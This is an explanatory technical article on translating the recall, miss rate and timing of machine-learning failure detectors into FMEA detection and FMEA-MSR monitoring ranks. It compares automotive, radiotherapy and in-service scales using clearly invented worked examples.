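# Translating failure detector metrics into FMEA detection ratings

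## What does a detection rating measure, and what does a failure detector report?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic way to work out how a product or process could fail and what would follow. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA* traces it to a US military procedure of November 1949. Engineers now also apply it to software and hospital procedures. An FMEA team often gives each possible failure a detection rating, a rank from 1 to 10 for how likely the failure is to go unnoticed. Machine learning researchers build failure detectors, or monitors, which score each output of a neural network in operation and raise an alarm when the output is probably wrong. A network with a good monitor should deserve a better detection rating than the same network without one. How much better is hard to say, because researchers mostly report monitor performance in metrics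 that have no obvious equivalent on a scale from 1 to 10.

### One row of an FMEA

An FMEA is a worksheet with one row for each failure mode. BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the British edition of the international standard IEC 60812, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". A component fails only in relation to what it is supposed to do. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres per minute. It may deliver nothing, too little, too much, or a flow that fluctuates too widely, so the pump has four failure modes and takes up four rows.

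A row from radiotherapy shows the rest of the columns. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide*, training material from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, considers the step at which staff import a patient's scans into the software that plans the treatment. One failure mode is that they import the wrong patient's images. The cause may simply be that someone picked the wrong name by hand, and the effect is a plan that gives the wrong dose distribution or treats the wrong part of the body. The team then assigns three ranks, each from 1 to 10:

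- Severity (S) ranks how bad the effect is if nobody catches the failure.
- Occurrence (O) ranks how likely the failure is to arise from that cause.
- Detection (D) ranks how likely the failure is to escape notice until it is too late.

If one failure mode has several effects, teams that follow *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), enter only the highest severity (S). A failure mode can also have several causes, and these need more care. For example, a patient may lie in the wrong position because a laser is misaligned or because a therapist was distracted. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) point out in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* that these causes can differ in O and D, but S is the same because the consequence for the patient is the same.

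A high detection rating (D) means that the checks are unlikely to find the failure. On the scale in Lundteigen and Rausand's slides, ranks 1 and 2 go to defects that the checks will almost certainly find, and rank 10 goes to defects that they cannot find. The name is easy to misread, since a 10 for "detection" sounds like excellent detection, and the slides at one point define D as the rank of the likelihood that the failure *will* be detected. Huq and colleagues define D more clearly as "lack of detectability", though they still head the column "Detectability" in their table of ranks.

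D also takes the failure as given. Huq and colleagues define it as the likelihood that a failure "will not be detected in time to prevent an event", where an event is a failure that has run its course and made the patient's treatment worse. How often the failure happens in the first place is a matter for O. In terms of probabilities,

P(undetected failure) = P(failure) × P(undetected | failure),

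and O ranks the first factor on the right while D ranks the second. A failure that comes once in ten years and that nobody could notice has a low O and a D of 10. One that comes every day and trips an alarm every time has a high O and a D of 1. The component's good behaviour during the rest of its life has no bearing on D at all.

The detection rating, D, comes mostly from judgement. Huq and colleagues expect the choice of D to rest largely on expert opinion, and the AAPM guide accepts that two groups may well produce different FMEAs. Lundteigen and Rausand add that the ranks can mean different things in each analysis, which makes them very difficult for companies to share. The rating for a neural network with a monitor can depend less on judgement than the rating for most hospital procedures, because engineers can run the network and monitor on recorded data and count how many failures raise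 an alarm.

Such a count belongs in the worksheet only if the team has agreed to rate the network with its monitor running, because a D based on the monitor's measured performance assumes that the monitor is in place. The IEC standard allows an analysis to include existing controls or leave them out. Huq and colleagues left them out, scoring every row as if no quality checks existed so that they could design the checks from scratch.

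### How a failure detector works

Some failures are evident at once, while others stay hidden. The standard example of a hidden failure, which Lundteigen and Rausand also use, is a standby pump that will not start, a fault that goes unnoticed until the pump is needed. A neural network's errors are mostly hidden. A network that overlooks a pedestrian still returns an output in the right format and at the usual speed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes silent failures as ones that cause no explicit software error but still do harm. Once a monitor is in place, the term can be narrowed to mean a wrong output that raises no alarm. The network's stated confidence is a poor safeguard by itself. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) notes that a network can be wrong with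 high confidence.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe the common form of failure detectors. For each input *x*, the network makes a prediction and a second function *g* computes a confidence score *g(x)*. The system accepts the prediction if *g(x)* is at or above a threshold *τ* and filters it out otherwise. Many monitors instead compute an alarm score *s(x)*, which is high when a failure is likely, and raise an alarm when *s(x)* reaches the threshold. If *s* = −*g* and the alarm threshold is −*τ*, the two forms are equivalent except when the score exactly equals the threshold. The score may come from the network's output probabilities, from disagreement among several networks or repeated runs of one, from how unusual the input or the network's internal activations are compared with the training data, or from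 inconsistency with neighbouring video frames or a second sensor.

The threshold turns this score into a decision, and it matters as much as the score. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more correct outputs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor that keeps learning after deployment. When the monitor updated its threshold only after successful episodes, it flagged 94.1% of the failing episodes by their end and raised false alarms on 8.2% of the successful ones. When it updated the threshold after every episode, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29.4% of the failures. Changing the threshold rule alone raised the share of missed failures from 5.9% to 70.6%.

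Some methods come with a guarantee about the threshold. The monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), also for robots, uses a threshold that changes over the course of a task. Its designers fit the threshold to the scores of successful runs. If new successful runs resemble the old ones, the share of them that raise a false alarm stays below a limit that the user picks. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, which are what D is about.

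An alarm is useful only if something responds to it. In the automated vehicle of *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor raises a safety flag when it finds objects unlike the training data, and the vehicle switches to a simpler perception method that uses geometry and no AI. In other systems, the fallback is often a human driver or the emergency brake. Ferreira and colleagues caution that handing over to a driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may not be safe on a motorway. They also note that most studies of such monitors do not examine what happens after the flag is raised.

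This gap matters for a detection rating because the definition includes the words "in time". An alarm that sounds after the harm has become unavoidable counts as a miss. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to specify the signal, threshold, required response and response deadline for every monitored condition. Few published figures are tied to such a deadline. In one set of simulated tasks, the monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* gave an early alarm on 48% of the failing episodes, but "early" there means before the robot's shortest recorded completion time for the task, which may have been too late to prevent the failure.

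### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A network detects pedestrians in video from a car's camera, and its developers test it on 20,000 frames for which they know the right answer. It is wrong on 1,000 of them. In 100 of these, the failure is severe because the network misses a pedestrian in the car's path. In the other 900, the failure is moderate because the network detects a pedestrian well clear of the path but gets the position wrong. At the threshold the developers chose, the monitor raises an alarm on 70 of the severe failures and 882 of the moderate ones, 952 in all. It also raises an alarm on 1,140 of the 19,000 frames that the network got right.

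| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (failure) | 952 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Network correct | 1,140 | 17,860 | 19,000 |
| Total | 2,092 | 17,908 | 20,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Recall, the share of failures that raise an alarm, is 952 / 1,000 = 95.2%.
- The miss rate, the share of failures that raise no alarm, is 48 / 1,000 = 4.8%, or one minus recall.
- The false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm, is 1,140 / 19,000 = 6%.
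- The share of alarms that are real, which research papers call precision, is 952 / 2,092 = 45.5%.

Of these, only the miss rate has the form of a detection rating, because it is the share of failures that go undetected. Only 45.5% of alarms are real, mainly because failures are rare. There are nineteen correct frames for each wrong one, so even a 6% false alarm rate yields more false alarms than there are failures to catch. If the developers improved the network until it was wrong on only 500 frames, and the monitor kept its recall and false alarm rate, the monitor would catch 476 failures and raise 1,170 false alarms. The share of real alarms would drop to 28.9%, but the miss rate would still be 4.8%. The share would drop because failures occur less often, and the worksheet has a separate column for occurrence.

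Accuracy is a worse guide. The monitor caught a failure in 952 frames and correctly raised no alarm in 17,860, so its accuracy is 94.1%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 95% and a miss rate of 100%. Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy is misleading on unbalanced data for similar reasons.

Even these simple rates depend on what counts as a failure. This is clear enough for a network that sorts images into classes, but a network that predicts a steering angle is always slightly off, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. The developers of many detectors instead test whether they can pick out inputs unlike the training data, on the assumption that such inputs are the dangerous ones. Jaeger and colleagues and Ferreira and colleagues both object to this. Their objection seems decisive for a detection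 rating, because D concerns the cases in which the network is wrong, and a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

### One setting against many

A detection rating describes one failure mode, in one system, with the monitor at one fixed threshold. Published results on detectors seldom take that form. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, reviewed how researchers evaluate detectors of unfamiliar inputs and found that all the work they reviewed included AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs across all possible thresholds. Researchers can therefore report AUROC without choosing a threshold, but the engineer who installs the monitor has to choose one. Jaeger and colleagues also recommend a measure that covers all thresholds,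 the average error rate among accepted outputs, though they grant that a single working point may suit some uses better.

Most of the papers that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reviewed also report a result at a fixed operating point. But the threshold behind it may change from one test dataset to the next, whereas a system in use must use a single threshold. They therefore tested a well-known detector, ODIN, at a single threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of familiar images. It missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images from one dataset, 11.4% from another and 50.9% from a third, which consists of photographs of house numbers. A worksheet with a row for each of these sources would need quite different ranks in the D column, even though the detector and its threshold stayed the same.

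The same metric name can also mean different things in different papers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat unfamiliar inputs as the positive class and others treat familiar inputs as the positive class, which changes what "false positive rate" means. In the invented example, the false positive rate is the 6% false alarm rate if failures are the positive class, but the 4.8% miss rate if correct outputs are.

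Recent work on robots examines alarms in operation more directly, but it still tends to combine quantities that an FMEA needs separately. *ReAP* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. For the pedestrian monitor this would be 94.6%, which is consistent with any miss rate from zero to 10.8%, depending on the false alarms. *ReAP* also averages the time to the first alarm over all failed runs, regardless of what went wrong. The 4.8% in the invented example is a rate at a fixed threshold, as a rating requires, but it also pools different failure modes, since overlooked and misplaced pedestrians belong in separate FMEA rows.

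Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had not, so a monitor's miss rate on a dataset may be lower than its miss rate in a vehicle. Evidence from actual operation is scarce. Of the 78 sources in which Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, and only nine had evaluated the monitoring in live use.

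## Which FMEA scale fits a detector that works during operation?

The published detection scales run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, but they cover different activities. Depending on the scale, a team rates a test on a prototype, an inspection at the end of a production line, or a diagnostic that runs while the customer drives. A rank of 3 can mean a proven laboratory procedure on one scale and an automatic alarm on another. The pedestrian monitor works while the car is moving, so its miss rate belongs on a scale for detection in operation.

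### Tests before release and inspections before shipment

In a design FMEA, engineers look for weaknesses in a product while they can still change the design, and the detection rating covers the tests they plan for that purpose. VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018) is a set of slides from the quality management centre of the German car industry association, VDA. The association was then merging its FMEA manual with that of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), its North American counterpart. The design scale in these slides counts only activities that take place before the design goes to production:

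- Rank 10 means that no test exists or that the test cannot find the failure.
- Rank 8 goes to a new or uncertain procedure that the team runs after technical release but before production starts.
- Rank 4 goes to a proven procedure that the team runs before technical release, on a product with a new pattern of use.
- Rank 3 goes to the same kind of procedure when the pattern of use has not changed.

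The rank depends on how mature the test is and how early it comes. In a correction to the published handbook, for example, AIAG (2020) changed the description of rank 7 from a proven method used late in development to a new, unproven method used early enough for the company to modify its production tools. Neither description includes the share of failures the test finds.

The design scale does not suit a monitor, as the invented example shows. The developers' run on 20,000 frames is a test before release, and it revealed that the network overlooks pedestrians. A team using the design scale would rate that test, so the rank would be the same whether the monitor caught every failure on the road or none.

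Process FMEA deals with manufacturing, and its detection rating covers the checks on a product before it leaves the plant. In the VDA QMC slides, rank 9 includes random audits of some products. At rank 8, a person looks, feels or listens for the defect further down the production line. Rank 2 requires a proven control that finds the error at the workstation and keeps the plant from making a defective product. Rank 1 applies when the shape of the part or the tooling makes a defective product physically impossible, which is prevention rather than detection. These checks don't help with a neural network's errors, because a car plant installs the same network in every car. An inspector might find a corrupted copy but would learn nothing about which frames an intact copy will get wrong.

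### Detection criteria for machine learning

Process FMEA can still apply to a neural network if the process under analysis is the one that produces the network. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues take this approach in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They divide machine learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analyzing feedback on the deployed model, and give each step its own failure modes. For example, engineers preparing the data may introduce a bias by handling missing values badly. The worksheet lists a known good practice for each such problem, in this case a standard procedure for cleaning data. Schmitt and colleagues describe their use of the detection column as "unchanged from standard practice".

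Their analysis includes monitoring as part of the process. At the deployment step, one possible failure is that poor monitoring lets the model's performance degrade unnoticed, and the remedy is to log predictions and set up alerts. At the feedback step, the remedies include watching for drift, a change over time in the data that the model receives. A detection rating in such a row reflects how likely the team is to notice that the model has become worse, not whether an alarm goes off for a single frame in which the network misses a pedestrian.

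Teams found the standard criteria ambiguous when rating machine learning development processes, so *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduced its own criteria for severity, occurrence and detection. It also added two stages to the pipeline, one for defining the problem and the hazards of the whole system, and one for constructing ground truth or reward signals, the answers or scores from which a model learns. The new criteria are still meant for rating development processes. They should help a team judge its chances of catching a labelling error before training, for example, but they do not measure how many failures a running monitor misses.

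The FMEA in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) comes closer, because it includes errors that a model makes in use. In one row, a model looks for lesions in a cancer patient's PET/CT scan. The analysts conservatively assumed that the model lacks robustness, and gave the row an S of 8, an O of 3, and a D of 10 because the error would be hard to notice. In another row, they chose a D of 3 because they expected the output to look more or less obviously faulty. These D ratings are judgements about how noticeable an error is, not measurements. They still suggest a sensible starting point for a network without a monitor, which is a D of 10 if its wrong outputs look plausible. Developers would need evidence about a monitor to justify a lower rating.

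### Detection in service

Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* does cover detection while the product is in use. Rank 10 is for failures that nobody can detect in service. The other ranks depend mainly on the type of check:

| Type of check | Possibly detects the failure | Most likely detects it | Detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, unplanned | 9 | 8 | |
| Offline, planned and periodic | 7 | 6 | |
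| Online, planned and periodic | 5 | 4 | |
| Online, automatic and continuous | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A monitor that scores every frame is automatic and continuous, so it will rarely get a rating worse than 3. In the invented example, "most likely" seems to fit both severe and moderate failures, so both would get a 2, even though the monitor misses 30% of the severe failures and 2% of the moderate ones. The scale may work well for choosing between a yearly inspection and a permanent sensor, but it is too coarse for comparing two monitors that run continuously.

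### The monitoring rating

The car industry has a separate analysis, FMEA-MSR ("monitoring and system response"), for products that monitor themselves. According to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, it first appeared in the joint AIAG and VDA handbook of 2019. SAE International's FMEA standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021), now includes it too. According to VDA QMC's *VDA TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), FMEA-MSR safeguards the customer's operation by controlling errors, while design FMEA safeguards development by preventing failures. Teams still rate severity, but they replace occurrence with frequency (F), which ranks how often the cause of the failure arises in relevant driving situations, and detection with the monitoring rating (M). Quality Training Portal advises that a design with no monitoring or response does not need an FMEA-MSR.

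M covers both the detection of a failure and the response to it, and both must come in time. The deadline is the fault-tolerant time interval, which AIAG defines as the minimum time a malfunction can last before a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The first edition of the handbook used the term "fault handling time interval" instead and defined it as a maximum. The correction is important because a safety mechanism has to be fast enough for the case that leaves it the least time.

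*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the related terms from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The fault detection time runs from the fault to its detection, and the fault reaction time runs from detection until the system reaches a controlled state. *Automating Fault Detection Time Interval in Automotive Functional Safety Using HIL Simulation* (2025) treats both as parts of the fault handling time. The requirement is then

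detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an overlooked pedestrian can lead to a collision after 2 seconds. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to raise an alarm and an automatic response takes another 1.2 seconds to bring the car into a controlled state, the total of 1.5 seconds is fast enough. If the alarm only alerts a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to do the same, the total is 2.8 seconds. AIAG instructs teams to choose an M of 10 when monitoring and response do not occur within the interval, so the second design gets a 10 even if the monitor catches every failure.

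The VDA QMC slides describe all ten ranks, which the following table paraphrases. "The interval" is the fault-tolerant time interval.

| M | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None, or not within the interval | None in time |
| 9 | Almost never, in relevant operating conditions | May not reliably come within the interval |
| 8 | In very few relevant operating conditions | May not always come within the interval |
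| 7 | Low probability that the system or driver detects the failure, responds within the interval, or both | See detection |
| 6 | By the system or driver, in many operating conditions | In many operating conditions |
| 5 | By the system or driver, in very many operating conditions | In very many operating conditions |
| 4 | By the system or driver, in most operating conditions | In most operating conditions |
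| 3 | Automatic, with high probability | Within the interval, with high probability |
| 2 | Always automatic, in all relevant operating conditions | Always within the interval |
| 1 | Always automatic, in any operating condition | Always within the interval |

This scale fits a runtime monitor far better than the design and process scales do, but its ranks are not easy to apply. Ranks 1 and 2 require the system to detect the failure "always". A monitor that applies a threshold to a score will usually miss some failures, so the best rank it can realistically get is 3. The slides do not define "high probability", so a team could disagree about whether a recall of 95.2% is enough.

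The unit of measurement also changes along the scale. Ranks 3 and 7 refer to probability, while ranks 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 refer to operating conditions. Recall is the share of failures that a monitor catches. If most test frames come from daytime driving, a monitor that catches nearly all failures in daylight and very few at night will still have high overall recall. Whether it works in "most operating conditions" depends on how finely the team divides them. To judge this, developers would have to label their test frames by conditions such as lighting and weather, and report recall for each group.

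Recall is also only half of what M covers. For a given failure,

P(detected and handled in time) = P(detected in time) × P(handled in time | detected in time).

If a monitor detects 98% of failures in time and the response then succeeds in 90% of those cases, the system handles 88.2% of failures. The remaining 11.8% is almost six times the monitor's miss rate of 2%. The miss rate is therefore only a lower bound on the share of failures the system does not handle, and the true share may be much higher. Ferreira and colleagues found that most published tests of monitors stop at the alarm, so few measure how often the response succeeds.

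The response can also change the severity rating. Quality Training Portal explains that a system response may remove the effect of a failure or make it less severe. For example, a car that brakes sharply after an alarm may inconvenience its passengers but avoid hitting a pedestrian. Teams need to distinguish the two effects because the milder one applies only when both monitoring and response succeed.

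Another limitation, according to VDA QMC's 2025 volume, is that FMEA-MSR starts from known operating states, so it cannot reveal risks from unknown ones. This is a serious restriction for neural networks, which can fail in situations that nobody thought to list. The volume does allow quantitative evidence, where available, alongside qualitative evidence, so a team can use a measured miss rate to support its choice of M.

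### Does M come with percentages?

The ten descriptions above come from a November 2018 draft that VDA QMC called non-binding. The corrections that AIAG issued in June 2020 confirm parts of the table published in 2019. They show that the table uses the fault-tolerant time interval and has a separate criterion for the response at rank 5. Under that criterion, the system or driver must be able to respond within the interval in very many operating conditions. The draft did not mention the interval at that rank. The corrections do not confirm the full list of ten descriptions, so the list has only the authority of the draft.

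Neither the draft nor the corrections attach a percentage to any rank. AIAG instead refers teams to an annex of ISO 26262 to determine how effective diagnostic monitoring is. Anyone who finds percentages next to the M ranks in training material or software should check them against the handbook.

If the ranks did have percentages, the obvious quantity to use would be diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that its diagnostics detect. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response*, which applies FMEA-MSR to electronic power steering, describes a design's coverage as depending on how many potential faults its safety mechanisms can cover. Engineers normally work out diagnostic coverage in a different analysis, FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis). They determine how reliably a diagnostic detects each failure mode, then combine these figures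 with failure rates to calculate the safety metrics in ISO 26262.

VDA QMC sees very limited potential for FMEDA in pure software, because software has no standard failure probabilities. Neural networks are a partial exception, since developers can run them on labelled data and count the failures. But this gives failures per test frame, not per hour of driving. Recall estimates diagnostic coverage well only if the test frames represent real driving and the count includes only dangerous failures.

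### A scale with numbers

For a scale with explicit percentages, one has to turn to radiotherapy. Huq and colleagues attach to each detectability rank an estimated probability that the failure will go undetected:

| D | Failures that go undetected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 10 | over 20% |

Later sections use this scale's figures as upper limits. A D of 5, for example, means that more than 1% but no more than 2% of failures go undetected. Huq and colleagues describe rank 1 as "0.01% or fewer", which supports this reading, although their table gives only single figures for ranks 2 to 9. With these limits, a sound measurement of the miss rate can give a definite rank.

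The ranks are unevenly spaced. Huq and colleagues describe their scales as closer to logarithmic than linear, and from rank 2 to rank 7 each limit is 2 or 2.5 times the one before. The step from rank 1 to rank 2 is a factor of 20, and the steps from rank 7 to rank 9 are much smaller. The scale therefore distinguishes between strong monitors much better than between weak ones. A monitor that misses 21% of failures gets a 10, the same rank as one that misses all of them. Reducing a miss rate from 60% to 25% would prevent many silent failures without improving the rank.

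The limits were also set for radiotherapy, which is very different from driving, and Huq and colleagues acknowledged that other scales were possible. On their scale, a failure counts as undetected if it persists through the course of treatment, whereas a car may have only seconds to detect one. Nothing about pedestrians justifies putting the boundary between ranks 6 and 7 at 5%. The percentages are a convention, useful because they are explicit and anyone can check a rating against them.

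For a monitored network in a car, the most defensible approach is to combine the FMEA-MSR criterion with the radiotherapy limits. The team would calculate the share of failures that the system does not detect and handle within the fault-tolerant time interval, then use the radiotherapy limits to convert that share to a rank. This rank is not an official M rating. SAE International requires a documented rationale and the customer's agreement for any deviation from its standard, so a team working to that standard would need both before using the borrowed limits in its worksheet. It would also have to keep the ranks out of the standard Action Priority tables unless it could justify matching them to official M ratings.

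| Scale | What the team rates | When detection takes place | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design FMEA, D (VDA QMC, 2018 draft) | Maturity and timing of tests on the design | Before release for production | None |
| Process FMEA, D (VDA QMC, 2018 draft) | Inspection and error-proofing in the plant | Before shipment | None for the share of failures found |
| ML FMEA, D (Schmitt and colleagues) | Controls on the machine learning pipeline | During development, deployment and feedback | As in process FMEA; tailored criteria since 2026 |
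| In-service detection (Accendo Reliability) | Type of check and its likely success | While the product is in use | None |
| FMEA-MSR, M (VDA QMC, 2018 draft) | Detection and response within the fault-tolerant time interval | While the customer uses the product | None in the draft |
| Radiotherapy, D (Huq and colleagues) | Probability that a failure goes undetected | Before the failure affects the treatment | From 0.01% to over 20% |

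## How does a measured miss rate become a rank?

The rank follows from one probability: the chance that the system does not catch and handle a failure of this mode in time. The team measures it with the monitor at the threshold it will have in the car. The chance of success extends the product given for the monitoring rating to three factors, because an alarm and its timing need separate figures:

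P(handled in time) = P(alarm | failure) × P(early enough | alarm) × P(response works | early enough).

The chance of an alarm is the monitor's recall for this failure mode. An alarm is early enough if it leaves time for the response before the fault-tolerant time interval ends. A response works if it prevents the harm. The radiotherapy limits of Huq and colleagues then convert the share of failures that the system does not handle into a rank.

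The following designs are invented:

| Design | Alarm | Early enough | Response works | Not handled | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alarm, reliable fallback | 99% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 4 |
| Slow alarm, reliable fallback | 99% | 90% | 100% | 10.9% | 8 |
| Fast alarm, weak fallback | 99% | 100% | 80% | 20.8% | 10 |
| Lower recall, few late alarms or failed responses | 97% | 99% | 99% | 4.9% | 6 |

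Three of these monitors have the same recall, yet their ranks range from 4 to 10. The monitor with 97% recall misses three times as many failures as each of those three, but its system gets a better rank than the system with the slow alarm and the one with the weak fallback.

The team can multiply the factors even if they are not independent, as long as it measures each one on the right cases. Suppose a network fails mostly in fog. For the response factor, the team then needs the success rate of emergency braking after early alarms on real failures of this mode. The rate over all test drives would be the wrong figure, because braking may be harder in fog.

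If every alarm is early enough and every response works, the pedestrian monitor in the invented example leaves 4.8% of failures unhandled, which gives a rank of 6. The limit for rank 6 is 5%, or 50 of the 1,000 failures, and the monitor already misses 48. If three of its 952 alarms came too late or led to a failed response, 51 failures would go unhandled and the rank would be 7. A real worksheet could not treat all 1,000 failures as one failure mode or ignore sampling error, as this calculation does.

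Some FMEA software already automates this conversion. DSI's *Detection Rating*, a help page for the eXpress program, explains that the software calculates the percentage of a failure's root failure modes that the diagnostics detect, then converts it to a rank from 1 to 10. Users can replace the default limits with their own. In DSI's example, new limits move the same partly detected failure from rank 6 to rank 8. A detection rate of 75% ranks 5 under the new limits but 10 under the radiotherapy limits, because 25% of failures escape. A calculated rank therefore means little unless the worksheet states the limits. The percentage counts failure modes, so it equals the probability of detection only if all the modes are equally common.

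### Detection delay

Recall does not measure how early an alarm comes. A monitor can gain accuracy by waiting, because a robot's mistake is easier to recognise at the end of a task than at the start, so choosing a monitor by accuracy can mean choosing later alarms. *ReAP* tests this directly with SAFE-MLP, a classifier that uses the internal activations of the model controlling the robot. When the researchers labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure, the trained monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.797, and its first alarm came on average 92.5% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. When they used labels that rose gradually from 0 to 1 over the run, balanced accuracy fell to 0.687, but the average first alarm came earlier, at 64.1%.

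The same work also compares when each alarm was raised with when the failure began. An AI model estimated the start of each failure from camera images, so the timings are approximate. In tests with the robot model OpenVLA, the monitor with the highest balanced accuracy was FIPER, which combines how unusual the camera image is with uncertainty about the robot's next action. It scored 0.808, but for the failures it detected, its alarms came on average almost half a run after the failure began. *ReAP*'s own monitor scored 0.770, and its alarms came on average 8% of a run before the estimated start of the failure. It also detected more of the 75 failures, about 61 compared with 51 for FIPER. However, the published figures imply that it raised false alarms on about 27% of successful runs, compared with 7% for FIPER.

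An average lead time is not enough to calculate the "early enough" factor. A monitor that warns very early of half the failures and too late of the other half may have an adequate average lead time but a factor of only 50%. The team needs the alarm time and deadline for each recorded failure to calculate the share of alarms that came before their deadline.

Computing time also uses up part of the interval. On the same graphics processor, one evaluation took 10 milliseconds for the image-based part of *ReAP* and 776 milliseconds for a competing method, Diff-DAgger, including the time to run the robot's control model. At ten frames per second, Diff-DAgger's result would arrive almost eight frames after the image it was based on.

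Designers often delay the fallback so that a single odd frame does not trigger it. *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (2026) measures the effect of this delay in a system that changes its perception configuration when a sensor degrades. The system took 6.6 frames from the onset of a fault to the new configuration with a fixed waiting rule, and 1.6 frames with a waiting time derived from a model of the faults, though it then switched about 30% more often. These figures are useful for an FMEA because they cover both detection and response. At ten frames per second, the difference is half a second, which would use up the entire margin in the earlier invented case, where detection and response took 1.5 of the 2 seconds available.

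### Frames and hazards

The miss rate of 4.8% is a share of frames, but a single bad frame seldom causes an accident. Most automated vehicles pass detections to a tracker, which stores the positions of objects and bridges short gaps. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated how long a gap has to be to become dangerous when a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres per hour. In the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or five frames at ten frames per second, is enough to cause a collision. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped vehicle in at least 14 frames before there is a danger of collision.

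Other systems may tolerate less. In the highway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late.

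A detection rating should refer to such hazardous events, since the system has to prevent them. The miss rate per hazard depends on the miss rate per frame and on whether the monitor's misses are independent. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of bad frames, every hazard lasts five frames, and one alarm is enough. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses all five frames in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of hazards, which gives a rank of 3. If it always misses either all five frames or none, it misses 30% of hazards, which gives a rank of 10.

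| Misses within a five-frame hazard | Hazards missed | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.24% | 3 |
| Independent, but only the first three frames leave time to respond | 2.7% | 6 |
| No alarm at all in 5% of hazards, independent in the rest | 5.1% | 7 |
| All five frames fail together | 30% | 10 |

The case with a rank of 7 is probably closest to practice, and it shows that a little correlation is enough to spoil the result. If one hazard in twenty is of a kind the monitor cannot recognise, the miss rate per hazard cannot fall below 5%. Longer hazards would not help, because extra frames of a hazard the monitor cannot recognise produce no extra alarms.

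Misses in consecutive frames are likely to be correlated. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a learned detector tends to repeat an error when it receives nearly the same input, and consecutive frames usually show the same object in the same surroundings. In one of their examples, a detector loses a car for three frames in a row, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light. Both conditions last longer than the tenth of a second between frames.

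They also calculate how much those three misses should lower a tracker's estimate of the probability that the car is still there. If the detector misses a real car in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability drops from 99.9% to 11%, because three misses in a row are so unlikely. If misses tend to persist, it drops only to 87.5%. The argument is about object detectors, but it should apply to monitors too, because a monitor computes its score from the same images or from the network's response to them.

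Whether errors are independent from frame to frame can depend on their cause. Salay and colleagues suggest that position errors due to rain may be independent, while those due to a car's reflective surface will recur in every frame. For the stopped vehicle, they assume independence. Their upper estimate of the detector's miss rate in uncrowded scenes is 6.7% per frame, and the approach lasts at most 55 frames, so the probability of at least 14 misses is about 1 in 87,000. If the detector instead missed a car either in every frame or in none, the probability would be 6.7%, almost 6,000 times as high. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not hold for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will keep missing the car. These misses are failures of the network and so affect occurrence, but assuming independence can distort a detection rating just as badly.

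Recent monitoring results also suggest, though less directly, that errors persist. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a network that finds road users in laser scans. Earlier monitors of this kind assessed each scan separately. Using four scans spanning 1.5 seconds raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. The gain might have been larger if each scan had provided independent evidence, but the monitor's simple summaries of the network's activations may also have limited the gain.

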